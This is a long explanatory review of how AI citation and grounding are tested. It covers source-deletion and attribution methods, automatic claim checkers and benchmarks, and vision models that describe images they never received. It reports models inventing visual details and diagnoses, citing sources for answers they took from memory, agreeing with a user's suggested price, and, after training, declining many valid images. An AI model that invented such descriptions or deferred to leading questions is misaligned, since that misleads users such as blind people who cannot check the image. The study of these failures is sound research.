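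An unchanged verdict may be correct, because the same facts may violate both articles or neither. Nor does a changed verdict always show that the model relied on the article, since merely rewording the question changed 14% to 23% of verdicts in one of the comparisons. In a fourth set of cases, the researchers replaced only the name of a precedent, with "Doe v. Roe", and at most 22% of answers changed. But a careful lawyer could have worked out the same holding from the surrounding text, which remained. The figures are also imprecise, with 30 cases per model in each comparison, but they do show that naming the right authority is weak evidence that the verdict depended on it.

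### Taking sources away

Researchers can also delete a source and see whether the answer becomes less likely. Suppose a model is given two passages, A and B, and answers that a bridge opened in 1932. The table gives the probability of that answer in three imaginary situations.

| Situation | With A and B | Without A | Without B | Without either |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Only A gives the date | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
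| Both give the date | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Both give it, and the model remembers it | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If only passage A gives the date, deleting A shows that the model depended on it. If passage B gives the date too, deleting either one changes nothing, so a tester who deleted them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model had used neither. Deleting both shows that it needed at least one. If the model also remembers the date, no deletion has any effect, whether or not the model read the passages. Changing the date in both passages would then be more informative. Changing it only in A might not be, because the model could take the correct date from B.

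The *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory, deals with duplicates by averaging a source's effect over every combination of the others, as *TokenShapley* (2025) explains. Write *v* for the probability of the answer with a given set of passages. With two passages, the value of A is

½ [*v*(A) − *v*(neither)] + ½ [*v*(A and B) − *v*(B)]

When both passages give the date and the model does not remember it, A's credit is ½ (0.9 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.9) = 0.4. B also gets 0.4. If the model remembers the date, both get zero.

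The number of combinations doubles with each added source. Five passages have 32 combinations, but a document of 98 sentences has about 3 × 10²⁹. *TracLLM* (2025) reduces the computation by adding the texts in several random orders and averaging the change each one makes. Testing one deletion at a time takes even less computation, and *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found it reasonable when computation is limited, but less accurate. *MaxShapley* (2025) needs under 7% of the computation of a standard approximation because it scores how well each source supports each key point, without deleting anything. Those scores may be a fair basis for paying publishers, but they measure how well a source supports the answer, not how much the model relied on it.

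ContextCite deletes random sets of sentences from the source text, calculates how probable the original answer is after each deletion, and fits a simple formula in which every sentence adds or subtracts a fixed amount. It favours formulas in which most of these amounts are zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. The method needs the model's internal probabilities, so an assistant's operator can use it more easily than a user can.

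When an agent searches in several steps, a document may matter because it prompts a later search, even if the final answer never mentions it. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) can credit such documents because it deletes one of ten search results at one step and replays the rest of the run.

None of these methods solves the problem of the remembered date. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested ContextCite and three other methods on models before and after training them on a collection of cybersecurity documents. Training changed the passages' scores, and the rankings from before and after agreed only moderately, at 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 is full agreement. A low score could mean either that a passage was irrelevant or that the model already knew its content. When they adapted the methods to tell passages in the training documents from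 passages the model had never seen, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Signals inside the model

Deleting text requires running the model many times, so researchers have looked for signs of reliance in a single run. One possible sign is *attention*, a set of weights that determine how much each earlier word contributes as the model produces the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and they do different jobs. When one model gave the distance of a kicker's shortest field goal, one head focused on the three field-goal distances in the text, while others focused on apparently unrelated words.

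Averaging across attention heads is unreliable. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) instead uses deletions on a set of training examples to learn which heads predict the effect of removing text. The method can then score new answers without further deletions. It is about as accurate as methods that delete text for each answer and several times more efficient. But because it is trained to predict the effect of deletion, it should have the same problem as those methods with facts the model has memorized.

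Abbas and colleagues compared ten ways of detecting when a model answered from memory rather than from their altered passages. They measured how often each method could tell which of two answers came from memory when the other came from the passages. Deleting one passage at a time did so in 54% to 67% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The best method compared the probability of the disputed date with and without the passages, and was correct for 79% of pairs on average. They still consider this method too inaccurate to act on, because it measures what the model knew rather than what it used.

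*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports much better results from probes of a model's activations. The probes distinguished answers based on the supplied text from answers based on the model's memory with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of up to 0.96. They also worked on question sets they had not been fitted to. When a model relied on memory where it should have used the text, or the reverse, its risk of error was 30% to 70% higher. But nobody can check the probes' classifications when the text and the model's memory agree, so using the probes in those cases relies on the transfer premise.

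### Citing during or after writing

Developers can have a model write its citations along with the answer, or finish the answer first and then search for sources. Wallat and colleagues point out that a citation found in a later search cannot be faithful, because the source played no part in writing the answer. A model that cites as it writes can rely on its sources, but it may not. For example, Command R+ drafts an answer without citations before it produces the version with them.

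Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches on four sets of tasks, nearly always with the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. Coverage is the share of the correct sources that appear in the answer, and correctness combines precision and recall. These are the results for the most advanced method of each kind:

| Task | During: correctness | During: coverage | After: correctness | After: coverage |
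|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Checking claims (FEVER) | 94% | 27% | 75% | 74% |
| Questions, short texts (ALCE) | 21% | 37% | 42% | 75% |
| Questions, long texts (LongBench-Cite) | 12% | 65% | 12% | 78% |
| Scientific citations (REASONS) | 27% | 97% | 26% | 99% |

Saxena and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off in which citing during writing is more precise and citing afterwards covers more, but only the claim-checking task clearly shows it. On the short texts, citing afterwards was better on both measures, and on the other two tasks correctness was about equal. The 94% is also hard to interpret because the paper defines recall and coverage in almost the same words. If they were the same, a coverage of 27% would limit correctness to about 43%.

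Human reviewers also preferred citing afterwards, judging 78% of those answers to be fully backed by their sources, compared with 69% for citing during writing. Even so, 37% of the answers with citations added afterwards, and 41% of the others, contained citations that were invented or came from outside the reference collection. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses. That is reasonable advice for a reader who will open the sources, but the comparison did not measure whether the model had relied on them.

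A third approach has the model select its evidence before it writes. This ties each statement to a source from the start but requires extra model runs. The model could still fill in a date from its training data while writing.

### If the source supports the claim anyway

Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, hold that citations exist so that readers can verify an answer. On this view, a model should cite a relevant document even if it already knows the fact. Similarly, a historian who remembers a date does nothing wrong by looking up a reference for the footnote. A reader who finds the date in that reference has good evidence for it, regardless of how the historian came to write it.

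This is right for a reader who opens the source. A reader who can't open it relies on the citation as evidence that the document supports the claim, and that evidence is weaker if the model wrote the claim first and then looked for a source. A search for matching words can also find a match for a false claim, as when Command R+ found Carl Weathers in an article about Nixon.

Whether a model used the source it cites matters most when the source has changed since the model was trained. Suppose a hospital's assistant answers 1,000 questions about drug doses, one for each entry in a guideline. The model remembers the old version of every entry, but the hospital has revised 50 of them since the model was trained. If the model answers from memory 10% of the time, whether or not the entry has changed, about 95 of those 100 answers will still match the guideline and 5 will give an outdated dose.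 An auditor would find that the guideline supports 99.5% of all the answers, but only 90% of those about revised entries, which the staff are least likely to know by heart. If the hospital revised the whole guideline, the overall figure would fall to 90%.

The five outdated answers also fail the test for support, so anyone who compared them with the guideline would catch them. Whether the model relied on the source therefore matters mainly when people check only a sample of the answers and trust the rest.

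Relying on the source doesn't help if the source is wrong and the model's memory is right. The most useful response then is to report both dates and the conflict between them, as the largest Qwen model sometimes did. Wallat and colleagues suggest that models should list "model memory" as a source when they use it. But the model would have to apply that label itself, and the larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested cited documents for answers from memory about as often as for other answers.

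## Automatic checks of a claim against its source

A person can check a few citations by reading the sources, but checking an assistant that answers thousands of questions a day requires software. A *grounding check* compares a claim with its source, usually automatically. Most of the recent citation audits use one, and developers can also run one before an answer reaches the user. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that takes an answer, a list of source texts and a citation threshold from a developer.

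### One sentence, step by step

*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small model for these checks, takes an example from an interview about airlines. A language model's summary included the claim that some airlines regard weather and labour problems as beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the interview, one speaker, Lin, expects airlines to make that excuse. Another, Trippler, replies that both problems are within their control, then adds: "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines, let's get it together."

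A full check of the summary has five steps.

1. Split the sentence into claims. It contains four: some airlines put weather beyond their control, some put labour problems beyond their control, experts disagree about weather, and experts disagree about labour.
2. Restore missing context. "Experts disagree" becomes "experts disagree that weather is beyond airlines' control", which a reader can understand without the rest of the sentence.
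3. Find the relevant passages. Lin's remark bears on what airlines argue, and Trippler's on what experts think.
4. Judge whether the passage *entails* each claim, meaning that someone who accepts the passage would have to accept the claim. Trippler concedes the point about weather, so the claim that experts disagree about weather fails. The other three pass.
5. Combine the verdicts. One claim has failed, so the sentence is unsupported.

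Write *M*(*D*, *a*) = 1 if document *D* entails claim *a*, and 0 if it does not. The verdict on a sentence is then

min over claims *a* of [ max over documents *D* of *M*(*D*, *a*) ]

Because the checker takes the maximum score across documents for each claim, and then the minimum across claims, a sentence passes only if each of its claims has at least one supporting document. A checker that does not split the sentence into claims needs one document that entails the whole sentence. It would reject "cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol" if one page covered the heart and another covered cholesterol, unless it checked the sentence against both pages together.

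Splitting a sentence into claims gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it accepts 95% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it passes a fully supported sentence with four claims only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). In the *MiniCheck* tests, splitting raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, lowered that of the best small model by 1.4, and made checking two to four times as expensive. Splitting does show which part of a sentence failed, which helps anyone who has to correct it.

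### How a bad split changes the verdict

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's free-market views. Carelessly splitting the sentence into claims produces "John Smith supports government regulations", which drops the electric vehicle context. A checker might then find that Smith opposes healthcare regulation and reject the claim, although the original sentence was true.

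A bad split can also make a claim too easy to confirm. If a sentence describes Stephen Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies and the splitter shortens it to "Miller has been described as an architect", a page about a building architect named John Miller would confirm it. If the splitter turns a sentence about the American flag's 50 stars and 13 stripes into "the flag has numerous stars and stripes", the claim passes without a check of either number.

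Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, uses a language model to remove unverifiable content from a sentence, look for ambiguous phrases, and then split what remains into separate claims. If the surrounding text doesn't make clear what a phrase means, as with "they will update the policy next year", Claimify sets aside the whole sentence, even if other parts are clear. This happened to 2.4% to 5.4% of sentences, depending on the language model.

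They compared Claimify with other methods on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot:

| Method | Claims that follow from the sentence | Checkable details that the claims cover |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

The claims VeriScore extracted were almost always faithful to the sentence, but they left out 44% of the checkable details, so a checker would never have tested those details. DnD left out the fewest details, but about 11% of its claims did not follow from the text, so a checker could fault an answer for something it never stated.

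To measure the effect of missing context, Metropolitansky and Larson wrote a fuller version of each claim, searched the web for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. With Claimify and Google Search, 6.5% of claims passed when the fuller version failed, and the reverse happened for 5.0%. So even with the best of these methods, about one verdict in nine depended on words the splitter left out. GPT-4o did the splitting and most of the grading, and the researchers checked samples of its work by hand.

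### Small models, large models and agents

The MiniCheck model has 770 million parameters, far fewer than a general-purpose assistant, and only judges whether a document supports a claim. Its developers had GPT-4 write training examples. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that established the fact only when combined, and then a document containing both. Leaving out one of the sentences gave a similar document that no longer supported the claim. The model learned from these pairs to combine information from several sentences and to detect when a piece was missing.

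The test used ten collections of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. It measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%. MiniCheck scored 74.7% and GPT-4 scored 75.3%. Running the whole test of about 13,000 claims cost 24 cents with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. Both scored only about 59% on answers to questions that experts had written. MiniCheck also gives no reasons for its verdicts.

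A large general-purpose model can act as a judge with only instructions and no special training. Metropolitansky and Larson labelled 80 claims themselves. GPT-4o's labels differed from theirs on 5 claims, and those of an older trained entailment model differed on 12 or 32, depending on how they set it up. They did not test MiniCheck.

A judge's accuracy also depends on how much of the source it reads. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on sentences from scientific papers, each paired with the work that its human authors had cited. GPT-4o accepted only 16% to 17% of the correct citations when it saw abstracts, and 36% to 38% when it saw full texts. Small differences in terminology could make it reject a correct citation. Jeong's audit of biomedical citations also relied on titles and abstracts, so its judges may have marked down some sound citations. GPT-4o is an old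 model, though, and a newer judge might make fewer of these errors.

Choi and colleagues instead propose CiteGuard, an agent that fetches more evidence before deciding. It can search the full text of papers and retrieve the sentences around a claim. They tested it on 130 excerpts from computer science papers, each with one citation removed, and counted how often it found the missing paper. With GPT-4o it succeeded 45.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for an earlier agent using the same model. With DeepSeek-R1 it reached 68.1%, close to the human score of 69.2%. With Kimi-K2 it found 59.7% of the missing papers in computer science and 55.0% of those in 20 physics and mathematics excerpts, but only 28.3% in 20 biomedical excerpts.

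These scores can't be compared with MiniCheck's, because finding the paper an author cited is a different task from judging whether a given paper supports a sentence. Several papers may support the same sentence equally well. When Choi and colleagues let CiteGuard with Kimi-K2 suggest three papers instead of one, its success rate rose from 60.0% to 75.4%.

### The FACTS Grounding benchmark

The best-known public test of whether models stick to a supplied document is Google's FACTS Grounding. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its second version. Each prompt contains a document, a request, and an instruction to answer using only the document. Two AI judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, check whether the document and request support every claim in the response that needs support. A response fails if it contains even one unsupported claim or is too vague to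 meet the request. The final score is the average of the two judges' results.

In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, ahead of GPT-5 at 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 62.1%. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, well below GPT-5.

The scores depend heavily on the judges. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently from the first version of the benchmark. The second version used the same prompts but different judges with revised instructions, which probably explains most of the drop to 74.2%.

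Cheng and colleagues tested the new judges against human ratings of 320 responses, of which people considered 252 grounded and 68 not. Their published rates imply these counts:

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ungrounded responses caught | 46 | 33 |
| Ungrounded responses missed | 22 | 35 |
| Grounded responses wrongly flagged | 69 | 42 |
| Share of flags that were right | 40% | 44% |
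| Share of passes that were wrong | 11% | 14% |

GPT-5 agreed with the human raters on 72% of responses and Gemini on 76%. Plain accuracy is a poor measure here, because a judge that passed every response would have agreed with the raters on 79% without catching any errors. GPT-5's balanced accuracy is about 70% and Gemini's is about 66%. Both scores are lower than GPT-4's in the older test, but a long response with many claims is harder to judge than a single sentence.

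Together the judges were also too strict. They would have given these 320 responses an average score of 70%, but people passed 79% of them. If the judges are equally strict with the responses on the leaderboard, the published scores understate how often models stick to their documents.

### A thousand claims

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims, 5% of which are unsupported, and a checker is right 90% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims.

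| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsupported | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Supported | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags (32%) are correct, because unsupported claims are so rare that even an accurate check flags more supported claims than unsupported ones (Bayes' rule). But only 5 of the 860 claims that pass are unsupported, so the error rate falls from 5% among all claims to 0.6% among those that pass.

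The usefulness of such a check depends on what happens to the flagged claims. An employee who can open the sources has to read only the 140 flagged claims instead of all 1,000, and will find 45 of the 50 errors. Software that deletes every flagged claim will remove 95 good ones along with the 45 bad ones. *Generate but Verify* (Filice, Haramaty and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that predict whether their own answer is faithful to the retrieved passages, so that an application can switch to another strategy when it probably isn't. If that strategy is to search again, a false flag delays the answer but removes no information.

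The more claims an answer contains, the more likely a checker is to flag at least one of them wrongly. If a checker wrongly flags 10% of supported claims and its errors are independent, about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of answers with ten supported claims would carry at least one warning. Readers who see that many warnings may stop paying attention to them.

Most checkers produce a score, and the developer chooses the cut-off between a pass and a flag. If 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, a lenient cut-off might catch 70% of them and wrongly flag 2% of the supported claims. The checker would then raise 54 flags, 35 of them right, and miss 15 errors, compared with 5 at a stricter cut-off that catches 90%. Which setting is better depends on whether anyone can follow up the flags and how much harm a missed error would do.

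### Errors that a checker is likely to miss

The calculation above holds only if the checker is equally good at finding every error. It may be much worse at finding errors that come from a misreading it shares with the model that wrote the answer. Suppose 20 of the 50 unsupported claims come from shared misreadings and all 20 pass. If the checker catches 90% of the other 30, it misses 23 errors in total, and the share of passing claims that are unsupported rises from 0.6% to 2.6%.

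Using a different company's model as the judge should reduce the overlap. Cheng and colleagues chose two judges partly because models tend to rate their own output favourably. But a different model doesn't help when it receives the same defective input, as in the Pilsudski archive, where three other models accepted the false count. A model can also sometimes catch its own mistakes. Zyskind's models rejected most of their own wrong claims about earlier research when they checked the cited papers separately. The overlap therefore has to be measured for each combination of writer and judge.

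Like the "according to" test, a grounding check treats the source as correct, so even a perfect checker will flag an answer that corrects a misprinted dose in a guideline.

Two other weaknesses showed up when Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, gave 22 people an article about the film industry and the data on 1,724 films behind it. The researchers had planted six claims in the article: three true, two misleading, and one that the data could not settle. Participants could inspect the data themselves or use an automatic checker built on GPT-4.1, which wrote and ran code on the data and returned a verdict of "verified", "misleading" or "unverifiable". Since several people checked the same claims, the researchers could compare 79 pairs of verdicts with their own labels:

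| Researchers' label | Verdicts | Checker agreed | Participants agreed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Verified | 45 | 44 | 42 |
| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Unverifiable | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 79 | 56 | 60 |

Most of the mistakes came from one claim, which presented an inference as a fact. Code can confirm that dramas had the highest average rating in the data, but that average does not establish the article's conclusion that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling. Claimify's disambiguation step addresses a related problem. If a sentence reports that John emphasised the support he had received, "highlighting the importance of mentorship", the remark about mentorship could be John's or the writer's interpretation. The checker has to determine which it is before looking for evidence.

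The automatic checker returned "unverifiable" only once in 79 verdicts. It checked the one claim that really was unverifiable five times, and labelled it "verified" or "misleading" each time. A program that answers questions by running code on a table will nearly always get some number back, even if the table lacks the data needed to check the claim, which may be why "unverifiable" verdicts were so rare. Five verdicts on a single claim are weak evidence, and a newer model might do better.

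Many checkers have only two labels, so they cannot mark a claim as unsettled by the source. MiniCheck's training and test data, for example, label a claim "unsupported" whether the document contradicts it or never mentions it. If an AI adds an invented "no masses found" to a doctor's note, "unsupported" is the correct label, but a patient might take it to mean that the doctor did find a mass. A third label for unsettled claims would prevent that misunderstanding.

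### A pass without the source

A user who can see neither the source nor the checker's working gets only a tick or a warning. In the tests described here, a tick was real but modest evidence. Of the 320 responses in the FACTS test, 21% were ungrounded, compared with 11% of those that GPT-5 passed. In the film study, 57% of all verdicts concerned true claims, and the published counts imply that between 67% and 73% of the "verified" verdicts did. A tick from the imaginary checker of 1,000 claims would be much stronger evidence, but the user would see the same tick.

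The tick also doesn't show how much the program checked. The program may have set some sentences aside as ambiguous, dropped a number while splitting the text into claims, or read an abstract instead of the paper. A more informative label might show that the program compared 12 of the answer's 14 claims with the full guideline, list the two it skipped, and give the share of passes that a recent audit found to be wrong.

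Someone with access to the sources would have to do that audit, and it would have to include claims that passed. Reviewing only the flagged claims shows how many flags are false, but not how many errors the checker missed. Missed errors are hard to find when the checker is accurate, because few passed claims are wrong. If 5 of 860 passed claims are unsupported, a random sample of 100 has a 54% chance of containing none of them. An auditor would need to read about 390 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

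## Claims about images and sound the user cannot inspect

A second vision-language model usually checks an AI model's claims about a photograph. If their descriptions differ, a blind user cannot look at the photograph to see which is right. The first model may have misdescribed a picture it received, for instance by reading "6mg" on a medicine label as "8mg". It may also have described a picture it never received, because the upload failed or the app left out the file. Researchers call a confident description of a missing picture a *mirage*. A sharper photograph can prevent a misreading, but it doesn't help if the model never receives the file.

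### Descriptions of pictures that nobody sent

For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them to models without the pictures. One was about the type of fracture visible in "this chest X-ray". They counted an answer as a mirage if it described visual details without expressing uncertainty or mentioning that the picture was missing.

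The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages over 60% of the time on average. Adding the kind of instructions that evaluators commonly use raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The invented details included car number plates and expiry dates.

The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose nonexistent medical images of five kinds, 200 times for each kind. It often answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but more of its answers named a disease. These diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Someone whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could therefore get a diagnosis of skin cancer. The bias towards disease may come from the training data, since people tend to collect and publish medical images that show something wrong. The researchers tested only Gemini 3 Pro for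 this bias.

### Why accuracy and written reasoning can hide a mirage

Asadi and colleagues then gave four models the questions from six standard tests of visual understanding, again without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across the tests and was highest in medicine.

Chance explains some of this. One of the tests consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology, so guessing would get about half of them right. A model that scored 70% with the images would keep 71% of its score by guessing without them. But the researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray test with the images removed. On questions it had not seen, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10%. Chance can't explain that result, so the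 wording of the questions and answer options evidently contained patterns that pointed to the right answer.

A model's written reasoning doesn't reveal a mirage either. Without an image, the models often described one that would justify their answer, and Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and those based on real images. Longer reasoning may not help. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reports that reasoning models reflected more when important visual information was missing, but were still poor at declining to answer. As one model reasoned, its attention shifted from the image towards the text it had already written.

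GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three tests when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. On one test covering 30 subjects, it did worse in 23, better in 5 and equally well in 2. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the question alone, while a model that proceeds as if the image were there also uses hidden patterns it has learned from similar questions. They did not look inside the model to confirm this, and an added instruction can change a model's accuracy for other reasons. The result still matters because test designers often ask a model to guess without the images to find and remove questions that don't need them, and this method probably misses many.

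### Results on newer models

Newer models still rarely mention that an image is missing. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove questions that a model could answer from the text alone, then gave the remaining 1,116 questions about laboratory results to 28 models, including Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra. The models answered 35.5% correctly with the images and 21.0% without them, or 59% as many. When the images were missing, the models said so in only 9.2% of runs. The other 90.8% may not all have been mirages, because the prompt asked for an answer and some models may have knowingly guessed.

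A carefully designed test can make accuracy depend on the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses 522 tasks that ask what people would infer from a picture or video, such as whether a car would fit between two others. The answers are free text, which makes guessing harder. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the pictures and videos and 6.6% without them, while people scored 93.1%. Most of the model's correct answers without the pictures and videos were to questions with two possible answers, where it picked one and invented details to support it.

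### Removing or swapping the image

The most direct test for mirages is to ask the same question with and without the image and compare the answers. Asadi and colleagues used this test to clean up benchmarks by removing every question that at least one of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This left 23% to 26% of the questions in each of three benchmarks. With the images, GPT-5.1 answered 15.4% of the remaining microscopy questions correctly, compared with 61.5% of the full microscopy set.

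The lower figure understates the model's ability to interpret images. It is below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options because the filter keeps questions whose wording leads these models to a wrong answer. The filter also removes questions that a model got right by luck. Three models guessing at random among five options would remove about 49% of a test (1 − 0.8³). Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned tests only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

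Software can run the same comparison on a single answer before a user sees it. If the answer changes when the image is removed, the model probably used the image. If the answer stays the same, the result is ambiguous, as it is when researchers delete a text source whose content the model remembers. Most chest X-rays show no fracture, so a model that examined an X-ray properly and answered "no fracture" might give the same answer without the image.

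An app can detect a missing file without AI by checking whether it attached one. A wrong image, such as an old screenshot or another patient's scan, is harder to detect. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) paired each question with four images: the right one, a wrong one of the same kind, one of a different kind, and a black rectangle. When the image was unsuitable, Claude Opus 4.8 answered without expressing uncertainty about 76% of the time, and GPT-5.4 about 97%. (The paper gives 57.3% and 72.6% because it counts all the images, a quarter of which were suitable.) These rates are probably too high, because the automatic judge checked only for uncertainty, so a model that accurately described the wrong image could count as producing a mirage.

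Miah and colleagues built a detector that uses a separate model to measure how well parts of the image match the question. It let through 10% of the unsuitable images, but its published accuracy implies that it may also have rejected up to 36% of the suitable ones. Its main score was no better than chance at telling the right chest X-ray from a different one, which is the mistake a doctor would be least likely to notice from the answer alone.

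### Detecting mirages inside the model

Researchers have also looked for mirages in a model's activations. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that mirages have two causes. A model may answer from patterns in the text without representing any image, or it may form an internal representation of an image that isn't there. Cleaning up the wording of test questions would address only the first cause.

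Probes were fitted to two open models, using answers the models had given with the image present. An answer counted as mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same one without the image, and as not mirage-like if, without the image, the model indicated it could not answer. One set of simple probes classified single answers correctly 72% of the time for the smaller model and 61% for the larger, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes that used the difference between two matched answers reached 92% and 77%, but an app normally has only one answer to judge.

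The labels are also uncertain. A model that reads an X-ray correctly but would have guessed the same finding without seeing it is labeled "mirage-like", so the probes may partly detect questions with predictable answers. The evidence for two separate causes is indirect, and Ben-Levi and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis.

### Training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Training penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. The best model that ignores the image has a higher average penalty than the best model that uses it, and the difference is

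*I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

where *H* measures the uncertainty that remains about the answer. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If half the answers are "yes", looking at the image saves 1 bit per question. If 95% are "no", it saves only 0.29 bits, so training gives the model much less reason to look. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns what to do with one.

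Their method first trains the model to match questions with the right images. It then shows the model each question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and one of a different kind, and teaches it to decline the last three. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the mirage rate for unsuitable images fell from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. These are the average results of four runs on one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

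| Image | Response counted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, different kind | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | Wrongly declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The unsuitable images were essential. In a separate experiment, training on only the right images raised the mirage rate from 45% to 96%, and adding unanswerable questions about those images still left it at 77%.

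Across the four runs, the models wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25% of the right images. In one run on another model, the mirage rate fell to 2.9%, but the model declined 44% of the right images. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often the wrong image arrives. Suppose it arrives in 10 of 1,000 requests, with the three kinds of unsuitable image equally common. By the averages in the table, training would prevent three to four mirages and cause about 120 extra refusals. A hospital might accept that if a refusal only means sending the scan again.

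A model that often declines to answer would be less useful to a blind person photographing a tin, who may have to retake the picture several times without knowing what was wrong with it. When Ahmed and colleagues blurred the right images, the share that one trained model declined rose from 29% to 63%. Many of those refusals may have been correct, but blind people's photographs are often blurred or badly cropped.

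### How blind people check descriptions

Blind people have worked out their own ways of checking what AI tells them. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people for *Misfitting With AI*. All but one were totally blind, and all regularly used apps that describe images or read text aloud.

Many participants learned an app's limits by trying it where they already knew the answer. In a familiar bar, one participant tried Be My AI, which uses a language model to describe photographs, and it named brands that the bar did not sell. Others used touch and sound to check an app's descriptions. When an app identified a package as possibly ice pops, its owner could feel through the wrapping that it was corn on the cob. Another participant could tell from the material that a shirt the app described as light blue was the lavender one.

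Participants sought out sighted people they trusted for important tasks and asked whoever was nearby at other times. One teacher doubted Be My AI's report of a vending machine in the staff room because they had never come across one in a school, but a colleague confirmed it was there. Expectations help people catch errors, but they can also make a true report seem wrong. They help little when an error is plausible, as when an app read "10/01" on a work document as 1 October when the date was 10 January.

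Participants also compared apps, but this did not always reveal the correct answer. One app described an object as a clock and another described it as a hat, and the user never found out which was right. Many participants wanted to challenge and correct results within the app. Some thought confidence ratings would let them skip bad results quickly, while others thought the ratings would slow them down.

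Challenging a result can produce weak evidence if the question suggests an answer. In a later study, Be My AI told a participant that a dog bed cost $699.90. He asked, "Does the price actually say $69.99?", and it gave the correct price. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which reports the exchange, points out that the system may have agreed with him without reading the photograph again. Asking it to read the price again, without suggesting an answer, would have been a better check.

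In one study, 11 blind participants used Be My AI for ten days and submitted 363 conversations. They trusted it less for finding things and judging distances than for other tasks. One did not trust it for "moving from one area to another", and another would not use it in the street because it would distract her from her surroundings. Some checked its directions with a cane or by touching the object. Participants preferred to ask a sighted person about medication.

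Participants still missed some errors. One knew that a bag of salad could not be as old as the expiry date the system gave her, but a few accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which were difficult to verify. One trusted the system to read packages because "the app would not invent information". The mirage experiments show that this assumption is risky, particularly if the text is out of the frame.

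### When several descriptions agree

Comparing apps takes time, so Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) automated it in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*. Their system gets three descriptions of an image from each of three models and summarises where the nine agree and differ. Fifteen blind people looked for unreliable claims in descriptions of nine images. For each image they had one description, a list of all nine descriptions, or the system's summary with a combined description.

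| | One description | List of nine | Summary and combined description |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong or speculative claims flagged | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
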